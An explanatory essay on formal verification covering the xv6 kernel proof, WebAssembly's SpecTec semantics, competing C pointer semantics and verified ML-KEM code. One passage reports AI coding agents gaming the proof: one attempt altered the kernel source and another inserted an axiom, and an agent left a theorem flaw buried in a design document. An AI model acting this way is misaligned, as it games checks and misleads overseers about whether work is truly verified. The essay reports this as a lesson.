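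Some commands fall outside the guarantee. In an example from Kaashoek and Zeldovich, the user types `echo xx > /sh`, which overwrites the shell program. After that, the theorem allows any output, even after a restart, but it still guarantees that the kernel's own data stay consistent.

This is a *safety* theorem, meaning it rules out wrong output but does not require any output. A system that never printed anything would satisfy it. The researchers ran xv6 to check that it does print something. The theorem also does not rule out information leaks, so one program might still learn another's secrets.

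### One ready-made core and a home-made computer

The Sail model describes a single core, including how it translates addresses, responds to interrupts and switches between user programs and the kernel. It leaves memory and devices to be defined elsewhere.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich therefore had to model the rest of the computer themselves. They connected eight copies of the core to a shared memory, two serial ports that carry the console's text, a disk controller that reads and writes memory on its own, and an interrupt controller that passes signals from the devices to the cores. They also modelled power failures, which can happen in the middle of an instruction.

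Their shared memory is a log of every store so far. Suppose again that x and y start at 0, and one core stores 1 in x (entry 1) and then 1 in y (entry 2). Each core has a timestamp, and a load may use the state of memory at any point in the log from that timestamp onwards. A second core with timestamp 0 can load y as of entry 2 and get 1, then load x as of the start and get 0. Arm allows the same surprising result. If the second core executes the right fence instruction between the two loads, its timestamp moves up to 2, the latest point it has read from, and x must then be 1.

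The log keeps each core's stores in the order the core made them. RISC-V's standard rules also let a chip reorder stores to different addresses, and the theorem does not cover chips that do.

The table shows how many lines of definitions a reader must trust to know what the final theorem means. It leaves out the bytes of the kernel and the initial disk, which the theorem includes as data.

| What the statement depends on | Lines of Rocq | Origin |
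|---|---|---|
| One RISC-V core | 21,212 | Official Sail model |
| Shared memory and the rest of the machine | 1,202 | Written for this project |
| Serial ports, interrupt controller, disk | 1,797 | Written for this project |
| Setup of the initial disk | 37 | Specific to xv6 |
| Permitted console behaviour | 1,591 | Specific to xv6 |

The shared model supplies 82% of these lines. Other systems on the same kind of computer could also use the 2,999 lines on memory and devices, which leaves about 1,600 lines specific to xv6.

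The home-made parts also needed validation. Kaashoek and Zeldovich wrote 77 small test programs and ran them on QEMU (a widely used emulator), on a RISC-V circuit board and on a simulated processor called CVA6, skipping tests that a platform did not support. For each result they observed, they tried to prove in Rocq that their model could produce it. This turned up 35 discrepancies. For instance, their disk model finished requests in the order the kernel submitted them, but QEMU's disk could finish them in any order. After changing the model, they had to redo part of the disk driver's proof. Their original memory model made every store visible to all cores at once, but QEMU produced results that this model did not allow, so they replaced the model with the log.

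### Specifications that cancel out

The specifications of the kernel's functions, which lie between the hardware and the console, fill 85,030 lines, all written specifically for this kernel. Another 145,938 lines, also specific to this kernel, define its data and its *invariants*, which are conditions that must hold throughout. For example, the disk's list of free blocks must never include a block that a file is using.

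Many of these specifications describe ownership. In *concurrent separation logic*, the method behind MachCSL, a proof that owns a memory location can assume that no other core or device accesses it. Suppose a lock protects a counter that several cores add to. While the lock is free, it owns the counter. The function `acquire` takes the lock and passes ownership of the counter to its caller, and `release` returns that ownership to the lock. The proof of the code between these calls can treat the counter as if nothing else were running.

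A mistake in the specification of `acquire` would not end up in the final theorem, which does not mention that specification. If the specification guaranteed more than the code does, the proof of `acquire` would fail. If it guaranteed too little, the proof of some function that calls `acquire` would fail. The researchers therefore did not have to audit the function specifications as carefully as the theorem itself.

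Trying to combine two proofs exposed a bug in xv6's console code. xv6 had one route for printing kernel messages and another for text from user programs. The agents proved each route correct separately, but they could not combine the proofs because each required exclusive ownership of the serial port. The bug occurred when the port's buffer had room for only one more character. Both routes could check the buffer before either wrote to it, then each add a character and overflow it.

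About 265,000 lines, a fifth of what the agents wrote, concern RISC-V programs in general, including rules for reasoning about each instruction. Someone verifying another RISC-V kernel could start from these lines but would still have to write that kernel's invariants.

### Bugs in the kernel and in the shared model

The proof uncovered 11 bugs in xv6, ten in the kernel and one in the text-search program grep. It also uncovered one bug in the Sail model and one in the model's translation to Lean.

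One of the kernel bugs had gone unnoticed because QEMU's default differs from the RISC-V standard. Operating systems keep *page tables*, which map program addresses to physical memory. Each entry has two bits that record whether the page has been accessed or changed. Under the standard, a RISC-V machine starts in a mode where the kernel must either update these bits itself or switch on hardware updates. xv6 did neither, but its developers had tested it only on QEMU, which starts with hardware updates on. The proof could not be completed on the Sail model, which follows the standard.

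The bug in the Sail model involved the same two bits. Suppose core 1 reads a page-table entry to mark the page as accessed. Before it finishes, core 2 clears the entry so that the kernel can reuse that memory. Core 1 then writes back its old copy with the accessed bit set, which restores the mapping that core 2 removed. A program could then reach memory that no longer belongs to it. Real hardware must check that the entry is still valid when it writes, but the model omitted this check. Kaashoek and Zeldovich noticed the bug when they could not prove their page-table invariant, and the model's developers agreed that it was real.

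The other bug appeared when an agent translated the finished proof from Rocq to Lean. In Sail, the expression "A and B" skips B when A is false. The Lean version of the official model always ran both, so when A was false, B could still change a register in Lean but not in Rocq.

If a processor model allows harmful behaviour that real hardware forbids, as with the page tables, a software proof gets stuck and someone investigates. A model that forbids behaviour real hardware shows only makes the proof easier, so the proof is much less likely to reveal the mistake. For example, the Sail model gives the small cache where cores keep recent address translations exactly 64 slots and assigns each page a fixed slot, although real chips can be built differently. The researchers found the mismatch when, in a test, QEMU kept a translation that the model had discarded. They did not fix it, so the theorem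 still assumes this cache design.

### What the AI agents needed from people

Kaashoek and Zeldovich typed 6,058 prompts to their agents, mostly Claude Code running in parallel sessions. Half of the prompts were 13 words or shorter, such as a request to finish the proof of a named function. The long ones were mostly design decisions. The prompts totaled about 160,000 words, roughly three times the length of the paper. The agent subscriptions cost less than $3,000, not counting rented computers.

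The agents were good at proving clearly specified functions but struggled to choose the right concepts for the specifications. For the file system, they described what each function did to the bytes on the disk. These specifications became so long and fragile that the agents could not finish the proofs until the researchers made them define files, directories and a directory tree. The researchers also had to do much of the work of deciding which lock should own which data.

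When a goal was unclear, an agent could spend days adding lemmas without getting closer to it. The researchers would then stop the agent, throw away its work and start a new one with a more precise goal. Three parts of the proof, including recovery from crashes, took three attempts each.

Agents also tried to get around a problem instead of reporting it. xv6 has a function that picks an unused record for a new file, and the agents could not prove that no other core would interfere with the record. One attempt changed the kernel's source code to make the proof easier, and another added an axiom. The researchers noticed the axiom because an automatic report listed every axiom the final theorem depended on. The agents could not prove the function correct because a bug in a related function briefly let two cores use the same record.

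A flaw in the crash-safety theorem was harder to spot. At one stage the theorem assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at every restart, so it proved nothing about whether files survive a power cut. Rocq still accepted the proof. An agent had recorded the problem in a long design document, but the researchers had not read it in full and learned of the flaw only when they asked whether all the projects were finished.

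Any change to the kernel's source can move instructions and break proofs throughout the kernel, which would make maintaining the proofs by hand unbearable. The researchers moved the proof to a new version of xv6 26 times. The typical update took 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts. The longest took 12.2 hours, partly because the specification had also changed. They also updated the Sail model three times, which took 10.9, 1.7 and 0.8 hours. The 10.9-hour update brought in the page-table fix along with other people's changes to the model, so even a project that benefits from a shared specification has to spend time keeping up with it.

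### When the processor has a proof too

The xv6 theorem depends on the accuracy of its hardware model. An earlier project avoided this dependence by verifying the processor as well. In *Integration Verification Across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System*, Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues (2021) proved the correctness of a small system that controls a lightbulb. Its application, device drivers, compiler and RISC-V processor were all defined inside Rocq. The system was far simpler than xv6, with one core, no interrupts and no page tables.

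The proof relied on the RISC-V semantics by Bourgeat and colleagues, not the Sail model. To see why nobody has to trust that semantics any more, let P be the machine code of the lightbulb program. Call the sequence of inputs and outputs in one run of the system a *trace*, and define three sets of traces:

- Chip(P) contains every trace that the processor design can produce when it runs P.
- Spec(P) contains every trace that the instruction-set specification allows for P.
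- Goal contains every trace that is acceptable to the user.

The hardware proof shows that the processor does only what the specification allows:

Chip(P) ⊆ Spec(P).

The software proof shows that everything the specification allows is acceptable:

Spec(P) ⊆ Goal.

The symbol ⊆ means that every member of the set on the left is also in the set on the right. Any trace of the chip is therefore in Spec(P), and so it is in Goal:

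Chip(P) ⊆ Goal.

The RISC-V specification no longer appears in the theorem, so readers need only the definition of the processor design and the goal to understand what was proved.

A mistake in the specification cannot make this conclusion false. Suppose the specification wrongly defines the ADD instruction as returning x + y + 1. If the processor adds correctly, it doesn't match the specification, and the hardware proof fails at ADD. If the designers built the same mistake into the processor, the hardware proof succeeds, but the software proof must then show that the program works with an ADD that is off by one. Either that proof fails, or the program does work on this processor and the conclusion is still true.

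If the specification were too vague, saying for example that ADD may return any number, every processor would satisfy it, but the software proof would fail for any program that relies on addition. The same reasoning removes the compiler and the source language from the trusted base, because one proof shows that the source program meets the goal and another shows that the compiled code behaves like the source program.

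The theorem still depends on the goal describing what people want, the mathematical meaning of the processor design matching the manufactured circuit, and Rocq checking proofs correctly. It also doesn't establish that the specification describes RISC-V as everyone else understands it. If the chip and the specification shared the mistake in ADD, the lightbulb might work perfectly while ordinary RISC-V programs failed on the same chip. *The Verified IoT Lightbulb* (Chlipala, Erbsen and Gruetter, 2020) provides some practical evidence against such a mismatch, reporting that the verified hardware worked with mainstream software and the verified software worked with mainstream hardware.

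The final theorem can omit the specification only if both proofs use it. *Foundational Integration Verification of a Cryptographic Server* (Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues, 2024) proves a theorem whose statement depends on no language definition except that of machine code. Readers don't have to trust a compiler, but they still have to trust the definition of machine code.

### Why the xv6 theorem still trusts its model

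For xv6, there is only a software proof. If Model(xv6) is the set of traces that the Sail cores and the home-made memory and devices allow, Kaashoek and Zeldovich proved

Model(xv6) ⊆ Goal.

To conclude anything about a real computer, one also needs

Computer(xv6) ⊆ Model(xv6),

and the evidence for that is testing, not proof. If the model leaves out something that the computer can do, the theorem remains mathematically true, but the computer may still print the wrong thing. The trusted base therefore includes the Sail model, its translation into Rocq, the models of memory, devices and power, and the script that turns the kernel's binary file into Rocq definitions.

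*COSMIC Formal Verification* (Ploix, 2026) outlines a method that could supply part of the missing proof. The method checks a processor core from lowRISC, which develops open chip designs, against a Sail specification. It translates the core's state before an instruction into Sail's terms and applies the specification to it. It then translates the core's state after executing the instruction and checks that the two results match.

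Joining such a proof to the xv6 theorem would require both to use the same version of the Sail model with the same optional features. If they used different tools, people would also have to trust that the model's translations for those tools agree, and the Lean bug shows that they may not. A proof about one core also doesn't cover how eight cores share memory or how a disk controller writes to it, so those parts would need their own hardware proofs.

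Until then, a mistake in the Sail model can affect several projects at once. The Ethereum Foundation describes a separate verification in Lean that also assumes the Sail RISC-V specification is correct. But the projects also share corrections, so the page-table error had to be found only once.

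## Programming languages: WebAssembly's official semantics and the unsettled meaning of C

Kaashoek and Zeldovich avoided defining C by verifying the compiled bytes of xv6, but their proof therefore depends on the exact code the compiler produced. Reasoning about source code requires a formal semantics of the programming language, and one semantics can serve every program in that language. WebAssembly has had an official semantics since its first standard, while C, the language of most operating systems, has several conflicting ones.

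### Typing rules and execution rules

WebAssembly, or Wasm, is a low-level language that every major web browser can run, and cloud services and blockchains now run it too. Few people write it by hand; compilers produce it from C, C++, Rust and other languages. Rossberg (2025), in *SpecTec has been adopted*, contrasts Wasm with most other languages, whose standards formally define at most a grammar and leave the rest to prose. The Wasm standard includes a complete formal semantics that is normative, so an engine that departs from it is wrong.

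Take the instruction i32.div_u, which divides one unsigned 32-bit whole number by another and drops any remainder. Wasm instructions take their inputs from a stack, a pile of values in which the last one added is the first one removed. The typing rule for this instruction is

i32.div_u : [i32 i32] → [i32].

The typing rule for a WebAssembly instruction such as `i32.add` requires two 32-bit integers on top of the stack, and the instruction replaces them with one. Browsers check a program against the typing rules before running it, a step called validation.

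Execution rules define what happens next, one step at a time. Breitner, Lindley and colleagues (2023), in *Wasm SpecTec*, show the pair of rules that covers every operation on two numbers. For division, these rules allow steps such as

(i32.const 7) (i32.const 2) i32.div_u ↪ (i32.const 3)

(i32.const 7) (i32.const 0) i32.div_u ↪ trap.

In the first step, the result 3 replaces the two constants and the instruction. In the second, there is no quotient, so the program stops with an error called a trap. The general rules refer to a set of possible results, which is {3} for the first step and empty for the second. For some floating-point operations, the set contains several results because the standard leaves open the exact bits that represent "not a number", and an engine may return any result in the set.

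Suppose a program puts only the number 7 on the stack and then tries to divide. No execution rule covers this, so the program would be stuck. Validation rejects the program before it runs, because the typing rule for division requires two numbers. *Type soundness* is the theorem that validation always prevents this kind of failure, and its proof has two halves. *Progress* means a valid program has finished, has trapped or can take another step. *Preservation* means the program is still valid after that step. Applying them in turn shows that a valid program never gets stuck, however long it runs.

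Researchers prove soundness once, and every program that passes validation then has the property it guarantees, with a and b both zero in the cost model. But that property is weak, like "it does not crash".

### One source for the standard, the interpreter and the proofs

Before 2025, anyone who wanted to add a feature to Wasm had to write the formal rules, a prose version in numbered steps, an implementation in the official reference interpreter, and a set of tests, all by hand. Researchers then copied the rules into a proof assistant, also by hand. The work was slow and error-prone. Breitner and colleagues wrote in 2023 that Wasm's long-awaited support for threads, which let a program do several things at once, had missed standardization largely because of delays in writing its specification.

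SpecTec, which grew out of a research retreat in early 2023, replaces the copies with a single source. Its authors write rules in plain text that resembles the mathematics. Narrowed to division, and with the names changed, the two execution rules look like this:

```
rule divide/result:
  (CONST I32 a) (CONST I32 b) DIV_U  ~>  (CONST I32 q)
  -- if $quotient(a, b) = q

rule divide/by-zero:
  (CONST I32 a) (CONST I32 b) DIV_U  ~>  TRAP
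  -- if $quotient(a, b) = epsilon
```

The code before the arrow turns into the code after it if the condition on the line below holds. "Epsilon" stands for no result. SpecTec checks the rules for mistakes, so an author who typed `$quotient(a)` would get an error message.

Printing the formal rules from this source takes little more than a change of notation. The prose is harder to generate because a rule relates a "before" to an "after" without giving the order of the steps. SpecTec works out an order by tracking which names already have values. The stack supplies a and b. In the first rule, q has no value yet, so the condition becomes an instruction to compute the quotient and call it q. The second condition introduces no new name, so it becomes a test. The resulting algorithm pops b and then a from the stack, pushes the quotient if there is one, and traps if there isn't.

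SpecTec can both print this algorithm in English and run it, so people can use the official Wasm test suite to check the same steps they read in the standard. The 2023 prototype covered Wasm 2.0 except for its vector instructions, which process several numbers at once, and it passed all 23,778 applicable tests in 21 seconds.

*Bringing the WebAssembly standard up to speed with SpecTec* (Youn, Shin and colleagues, 2024) reports a fuller evaluation, in which SpecTec again passed every applicable test. SpecTec also detected old errors that had since been corrected in the standard, and found ten new ones in five proposals that were ready for inclusion in the next version. The new errors are better evidence of SpecTec's value than the perfect test score, because the people who prepared the proposals had missed them.

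The test score covers the execution rules but not the typing rules, because as of March 2025 the generated interpreter still called the older reference interpreter to decode and validate programs. The standard's section on arithmetic was also still written by hand. The rules above determine when a division traps, but that section defines `$quotient`.

In March 2025, the Wasm Community Group, which develops the standard, voted to write future editions in SpecTec. The first was Wasm 3.0, which Rossberg (2025) announced that September. It was a difficult edition to start with because it added 64-bit memory addresses, exceptions and automatic memory management. Some of its features had been in development for six or eight years.

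Wasm 3.0 also shows how one specification can serve users with conflicting needs. For speed, the standard allows some new vector instructions to give different results on different processors, within a fixed list of choices. But every computer on a blockchain has to get the same answer, so the standard also defines a deterministic profile, which fixes one result for each instruction that otherwise allows several.

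### Definitions for proof assistants

Researchers were writing Wasm definitions for proof assistants long before SpecTec. Conrad Watt formalized the 2017 draft in Isabelle and found errors, which the designers fixed before they published the standard. *Two Mechanisations of WebAssembly 1.0*, by Watt, Rao and colleagues, describes this history and presents definitions of the first official version in both Isabelle and Rocq. In *Designing and Maintaining an Efficient WebAssembly Mechanisation* (2025), Rao updated the Rocq definitions to Wasm 2.0 and found several more errors in the standard.

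Rao observes that researchers publish many formal language definitions once and never update them. The Wasm group did update theirs, but could not keep up with the language. In June 2025, the hand-written Rocq version covered Wasm 2.0 and one later feature, according to *Utilising and Scaling the WebAssembly Semantics*, a report by Ahmed, Rossberg and colleagues on a seminar held that month. Wasm 3.0 came out three months later.

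Generated definitions should remove most of this upkeep, but they also lag behind the standard. Breitner (2023) wrote the first generator, for Lean, over an Easter holiday, when the SpecTec source was still incomplete. Later work concentrated on Rocq, and by March 2025 researchers had used the generated Rocq definitions to prove soundness for the Wasm 1.0 part of the language. Imperial College London has since reported proofs for both 1.0 and 2.0, but these are still one edition behind the standard. For Isabelle and Lean, the seminar report describes only plans for a common design that would let SpecTec generate definitions for several proof assistants.

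A proof about hand-written definitions applies to a researcher's copy of the standard, which people can only compare with the original by eye. Generated definitions come from the same source as the printed standard, so a proof about them is much closer to a proof about the standard itself. Readers still have to trust the generator, and the "A and B" bug in the Lean version of the Sail model is an example of what can go wrong.

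Other projects have built on the hand-written definitions, so they did not have to define Wasm first. Meier, Jensen and colleagues used them in *CertiCoq-Wasm* to verify the part of a compiler that turns Rocq programs into Wasm. Rao helped build Iris-Wasm, a logic for proving properties of individual Wasm programs.

A guarantee about Wasm code holds when the code runs only if the engine translates it into machine instructions correctly. At the 2025 seminar, Chris Fallin presented checks on the compiler inside Wasmtime, a widely used engine. The checks compare the compiler's translation rules for Arm with definitions derived automatically from Arm's own ASL specification, so the checkers don't have to write their own model of Arm. The checks caught known bugs, including one from 2023 that was among the most severe security bugs in Wasmtime's history.

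The official semantics does not suit some analysis tools, because its execution rules use temporary extra instructions to keep track of nested blocks of code. Guannan Wei told the seminar about an alternative semantics that avoids these extra instructions. As with RISC-V, every alternative needs its own evidence that it agrees with the official version.

### A theorem about every program

CompCert is a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and others verified in Rocq. Its main theorem applies to every program that it compiles. Let Behav(P) be the set of behaviours that the semantics allows for a program P, where a behaviour includes the program's inputs and outputs and whether it ever stops. If CompCert turns a source program S into machine-level code T, and S has no undefined behaviour, then

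Behav(T) ⊆ Behav(S).

In other words, the compiled code does only what the source program allows. *Undefined behaviour* is the C standard's term for errors, such as writing past the end of an array, after which the standard allows the program to do anything.

The two sets need not be equal. Suppose a program computes f() + g(), where f prints the letter F and g prints G. C does not fix which function runs first, so the source allows both FG and GF. Compiled code that always prints FG is correct, because {FG} is contained in {FG, GF}. Code that printed FF would violate the theorem.

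Sandrine Blazy told the Wasm seminar that CompCert has 18 passes and nine intermediate languages. Let P₀ be the source program and Pᵢ the program after pass i, so that P₁₈ is the final code. A proof about each pass shows that Behav(Pᵢ₊₁) ⊆ Behav(Pᵢ), and chaining the 18 results gives the theorem above. The definitions of the intermediate languages drop out of the final theorem, as the RISC-V specification did in the lightbulb proof. Readers have to trust only the definitions of C and assembly language, Rocq, and the few parts of the compiler that the proof does not cover.

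A single theorem can cover so many programs because each program serves as its own specification, as the old x86-64 code did in Ueyama and Shinagawa's experiment. The theorem therefore doesn't show whether the program does what its user wants. If a programmer types < instead of > and the program sorts a list backwards, CompCert will produce machine code that also sorts it backwards.

To rule out that mistake, someone has to write a goal for the program and prove that

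Behav(S) ⊆ Goal.

This and CompCert's theorem together imply Behav(T) ⊆ Goal, a guarantee about the code that runs. The second proof must also show that S has no undefined behaviour, because CompCert's theorem gives no such guarantee for programs that do. The two proofs can be combined only if they use the same definition of C.

### What a C pointer means

The trouble is that people do not agree on a definition of C. The hardest disagreements concern pointers, the values that C programs use to refer to places in memory. A pointer may be nothing more than the number of a memory address. Or it may also carry its *provenance*, a record of which variable or block of memory it came from. The following program shows why the choice matters:

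```
int x = 1, y = 2;
int *p = &x + 1;
int *q = &y;
if (p == q) { *q = 11; printf("%d", y); }
```

The second line makes p point just past the end of x, which C permits as long as the program doesn't read or write there. The third makes q point to y. If the compiler places y directly after x, both pointers hold the same address. The program may then store 11 in y through q and print 11.

A compiler that treats pointers as plain numbers can replace q with p in the last line, because the two are equal. A compiler that takes provenance into account can assume that a write through p, which came from x, never changes y, so it can print 2 without reading y again. Each optimization is correct under its own view of pointers, but if one compiler makes both, the program prints 2, which neither view allows.

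GCC mixes the two views, according to Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod. Its middle end, which does much of the optimization, assumes that provenance matters, while its back end, which produces the machine code, assumes that pointers are just integers. The prose standard never settled the question clearly enough to make either part simply wrong. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod add that such mismatches can be too difficult to fix once people have built on them.

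CompCert's developers needed a definition of C that they could compile correctly, so they chose answers to questions that C leaves unsettled. In CompCert, a pointer is a block of memory and a position within that block. A pointer derived from x never becomes a pointer to y, however far the program moves it. This makes proofs easier but excludes some real programs, such as those that store information in the spare bits of an address.

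Cerberus, a semantics developed at the University of Cambridge and described in Kayvan Memarian's 2023 thesis, is instead meant to establish what the C standard means and what working C programmers rely on, including where the two conflict. It translates a C program into a simpler language that makes the order of evaluation explicit. It can then explore the allowed behaviours of a small program and report any undefined behaviour. Users can choose between several memory models to compare the effects of different pointer rules. The table shows how the answers differ.

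| Question | GCC | CompCert's definition | Cerberus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which call runs first in f() + g()? | It picks one | Either may | It can explore both orders |
| What is the largest `int` plus 1? | It may assume this never happens | The smallest `int` | Undefined behaviour |
| Can a pointer derived from x write to its neighbour y? | Parts of the compiler differ | No | Not in its provenance models |

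Because of these differences, a proof based on one definition of C may not hold under another. Under CompCert's definition, one can prove that `x + 1 > x` is false when `x` is the largest `int`, because the sum wraps around to the smallest. GCC may optimize the same comparison to "true". A programmer who relied on the proof and then compiled with GCC could get the wrong answer, even though the proof was sound.

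Rust avoids many of these problems in ordinary code because its compiler rejects programs that could misuse memory. But programmers can mark code as *unsafe* to switch off some of those checks, and the exact rules for pointers in unsafe code are still a research topic. Miri, an interpreter that reports undefined behaviour as a Rust program runs, implements the current proposals. Some verification tools avoid the question by supporting mainly safe Rust. One of them, Aeneas, needs models of Rust's standard library.

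Both languages also have a gap in how they define concurrency. Programmers who need speed can let threads share data through "relaxed" operations, which give few guarantees about the order in which other threads see changes. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod write that no fast high-level language has a satisfactory definition of what such programs may do. The seminar report notes that new threading features in Wasm will require extending SpecTec, which could be onerous.

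### Who pays for a definition that everyone needs

Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod think the main obstacle is money and incentives, because researchers have shown that they can formalize even messy old technology. They call this a market failure. No company controls the C specification, and a company that paid to improve it would also help its competitors, as with processor models. Most of the harm from faulty software falls on users and society rather than on the companies that rush products to market.

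Suppose that a good definition of C costs $200 million and saves each of 100 companies $5 million. The total savings would be $500 million, so the definition is worth building. But a company that paid for it alone would lose $195 million, so each would rather wait for somebody else to pay. A popular language can therefore have far more users than are needed to justify the cost of a definition, and still have nobody willing to fund it.

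Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod argue that public research funding does not fill the gap. The project would be bigger than a typical grant from the European Research Council or a programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency. Splitting it into ordinary grants would not work well, because separate groups would define C, Rust and the processor in incompatible ways. Universities also struggle to keep the people who could do the work, since companies offer them many times an academic salary. The two therefore call for a coordinated effort costing hundreds of millions of dollars, which they describe as a tiny fraction of current spending on AI.

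They don't break down that figure, and AI may reduce it. Ueyama and Shinagawa drafted most of an x86-64 model in four weeks. For C, though, drafting is the easier part. An AI could write out either of GCC's two interpretations of pointers, but compiler developers would still have to agree on one and change the code that relies on the other.

WebAssembly is a partial counterexample to the argument. It belongs to the whole industry, and its main backers, Google, Mozilla, Apple and Microsoft, compete with one another. Yet its standards body has maintained a complete formal semantics since the first edition, by requiring formal rules for every new feature. Whoever wants a feature has to make sure someone writes its rules, so companies cannot all wait for somebody else. Browser makers also had a strong reason to agree on details, because website developers cannot choose which browser a visitor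 uses, so differences between browsers cause trouble for everyone.

C's standards committee would find it hard to copy this, because Wasm's designers wrote the formal rules before most Wasm programs existed, whereas any precise definition of C will conflict with some existing program or compiler. *P4-SpecTec* (2026) argues that SpecTec succeeded with Wasm, and ESMeta with JavaScript, because each language already had an authoritative standard. ESMeta is a tool that turns JavaScript's prose standard into algorithms a computer can run, and the standard's maintainers now use it in their automatic checks. P4, a language for programming network equipment, had no such standard, so its researchers had to redesign SpecTec. *SpecTrum* (2026) describes using the redesigned tool for the rules by which Ethereum's computers agree on the state of their blockchain.

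Wasm also supports part of the argument. Much of the work on SpecTec came from universities, including KAIST in South Korea, Imperial College London, Edinburgh and Cambridge. The printed rules and prose, which the standards body needs to publish, were ready for Wasm 3.0, but the Rocq definitions, which no browser maker needs to ship a product, still depend on academic researchers.

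## A cryptographic standard specified once: ML-KEM in Microsoft's SymCrypt

A model of a processor or a language defines how programs behave, but a correctness theorem also needs a statement of what the particular program should do. For cryptographic code, a published standard can supply that statement. FIPS 203, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2024, defines ML-KEM, a way for two computers to agree on a secret over a network that others can read.

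ML-KEM lets two parties, such as a browser and a server, agree on a secret that they use to encrypt their traffic. The browser generates a public and a private key and sends the public one to the server. The server runs *encapsulation*, which produces a 32-byte secret and a *ciphertext*, a scrambled message from which only the holder of the private key can recover the secret. The server sends back the ciphertext, and the browser runs *decapsulation* to get the secret. A large quantum computer could break older methods of doing this. Attackers can record traffic now and decrypt it once they have such a computer, so companies are adopting ML-KEM early, according to Amazon Science's *Verifying and optimizing post-quantum cryptography at Amazon* (2026).

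### Why a standard makes a good specification

Implementations from different companies must work together, so they need to produce the same bytes from the same inputs. One goal therefore fits all of them, and the bespoke part b in the cost model is close to zero. NIST also did much of the writing of that goal, since the standard sets out each step in pseudocode.

Validation is also easier. Key generation and encapsulation normally use random numbers, so each run gives a different result, but FIPS 203 also defines internal algorithms that take the random values as inputs. As *A Reproducibility Protocol for Cross-Implementation Evaluation of Post-Quantum ACVP Test Vectors* (2026) explains, a tester can supply fixed values and compare the keys, ciphertexts and secrets with the expected bytes.

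People have verified cryptographic code for years. HACL*, a library developed by Inria and Microsoft Research, came out of Project Everest, which began in 2016 and aimed to produce verified replacements for the software behind secure websites (Ahman and colleagues, 2026). The library's developers write code in F*, a verification language, and translate it to C, which Firefox uses. Fiat-Crypto similarly uses Rocq to produce verified code for modular arithmetic, which Google uses in its BoringSSL library. In both cases a tool produces the final code, and engineers worry that they will be unable to maintain it.

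In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026) instead verified code that Microsoft's engineers had already written. The code is part of SymCrypt, the main cryptographic library in Windows and Azure Linux, which Microsoft is gradually moving from C to Rust. The researchers also wrote and verified experimental code for other algorithms.

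### Copying the standard into Lean

The hardest part of ML-KEM to specify well is the *number-theoretic transform*, or NTT, a method for multiplying polynomials quickly. ML-KEM's polynomials have 256 coefficients, each a whole number from 0 to 3,328. Larger numbers wrap around, so 3,329 counts as 0. Similarly, X²⁵⁶ counts as −1, which keeps every product down to 256 coefficients. Multiplying each coefficient of one polynomial by each coefficient of the other takes 65,536 multiplications, while the NTT method takes a few thousand.

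A version with two coefficients shows the idea. Let numbers wrap around at 13 and let X² count as −1. Since 5² = 25, which is also −1 here, X can be either 5 or −5. The transform of a polynomial is its value at these two points:

a + bX → (a + 5b, a − 5b).

This turns 1 + 2X into (11, 4) and 3 + X into (8, 11). Multiplying the first entries gives 88, which wraps around to 10, and multiplying the second entries gives 44, which wraps to 5. Multiplying the polynomials directly gives 3 + 7X + 2X², which reduces to 1 + 7X, and its transform is also (10, 5). So after the transform, the product takes two multiplications instead of four, and a reverse transform recovers the answer.

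ML-KEM applies the same step to pairs of coefficients in seven rounds, using different powers of 17 instead of the 5. The table compares the standard's three innermost lines with the Lean version by Ho and colleagues, with one variable renamed. `len` is the distance between the two coefficients in a pair.

| FIPS 203 | Lean |
|---|---|
| t ← zeta · f̂[j + len] | `let t := zeta * f[j + len]` |
| f̂[j + len] ← f̂[j] − t | `f := f.set (j + len) (f[j] - t)` |
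| f̂[j] ← f̂[j] + t | `f := f.set j (f[j] + t)` |

Ho and colleagues deliberately kept the Lean specification close to the standard. Where Lean offers a neater way to write a loop, they kept the standard's loop and proved separately that the neater version is equivalent. Reviewers can therefore compare the specification with the standard symbol by symbol, which matters because AI agents helped with some of the transcription. The specification also runs, though much more slowly than the Rust code, and the researchers tested it on the official test vectors to catch copying mistakes.

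### Proving what the standard only asserts

A faithful copy of the pseudocode can still leave a reader unsure whether the pseudocode is right. Barbosa, Bhargavan and colleagues, in *Formal Specifications for Certifiable Cryptography* (2024), point out that the NTT is usually an optimization, so it is odd to find it in a specification. The standard lists the steps in almost as much detail as an implementation, and a reader can't easily see from them that the inverse transform undoes the forward one.

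Ho and colleagues therefore proved that the Lean NTT is a *ring isomorphism*. This means that each polynomial can be recovered from its transform, and that adding or multiplying two transforms gives the transform of the polynomials' sum or product, as in the example with (10, 5). The standard informally describes the NTT this way. The proof uses definitions of finite fields and polynomials from Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library.

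They also proved a claim about failures. ML-KEM hides the secret by adding small random errors, and very rarely these add up so that the two sides end up with different secrets. The standard gives upper bounds on the probability of this, and the Lean proof establishes them. An earlier project went only part of the way. In 2024, Almeida, Arranz Olmos and colleagues, in *Formally verifying Kyber Episode V*, defined the distribution of the errors precisely but relied on a heuristic calculation for the number itself. (Kyber is the design from which NIST developed ML-KEM.)

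### From Rust to Lean

The next step is to connect this specification to the Rust code, using a tool called Aeneas. The following lines, simplified from SymCrypt, replace a number x with its remainder after division by 3,329:

```
let k = (*x * 1290168) >> 32;
*x = *x - k * 3329;
```

Division is slow, so the code multiplies by 1,290,168 (2³² divided by 3,329, rounded up) and shifts the result right by 32 places, which divides it by 2³². If x is 5,000, then k is 1 and x becomes 1,671.

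The code overwrites x in memory. In C, a proof would have to show that no other pointer refers to the same place. Rust's compiler already guarantees that nothing else can use a value while one piece of code can change it. Aeneas relies on this to translate the code into a Lean function that takes the old x and returns the new one, with no mention of memory. The translation also marks each step that could make the Rust program stop with an error, such as a subtraction that goes below zero. Ho and colleagues then prove that for every x below 6,658, the function finishes without an error and returns the correct remainder.

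The theorem about the whole NTT has the same form. If the array holds valid coefficients, the Rust function returns the array that represents the result of the Lean specification.

Aeneas has limited support for translating unsafe Rust and none for raw pointers or concurrency. Where SymCrypt needs such code, people model it by hand. For example, SymCrypt wipes secrets from memory by calling outside code through a raw pointer, and the proof assumes as an axiom that this sets every element to zero.

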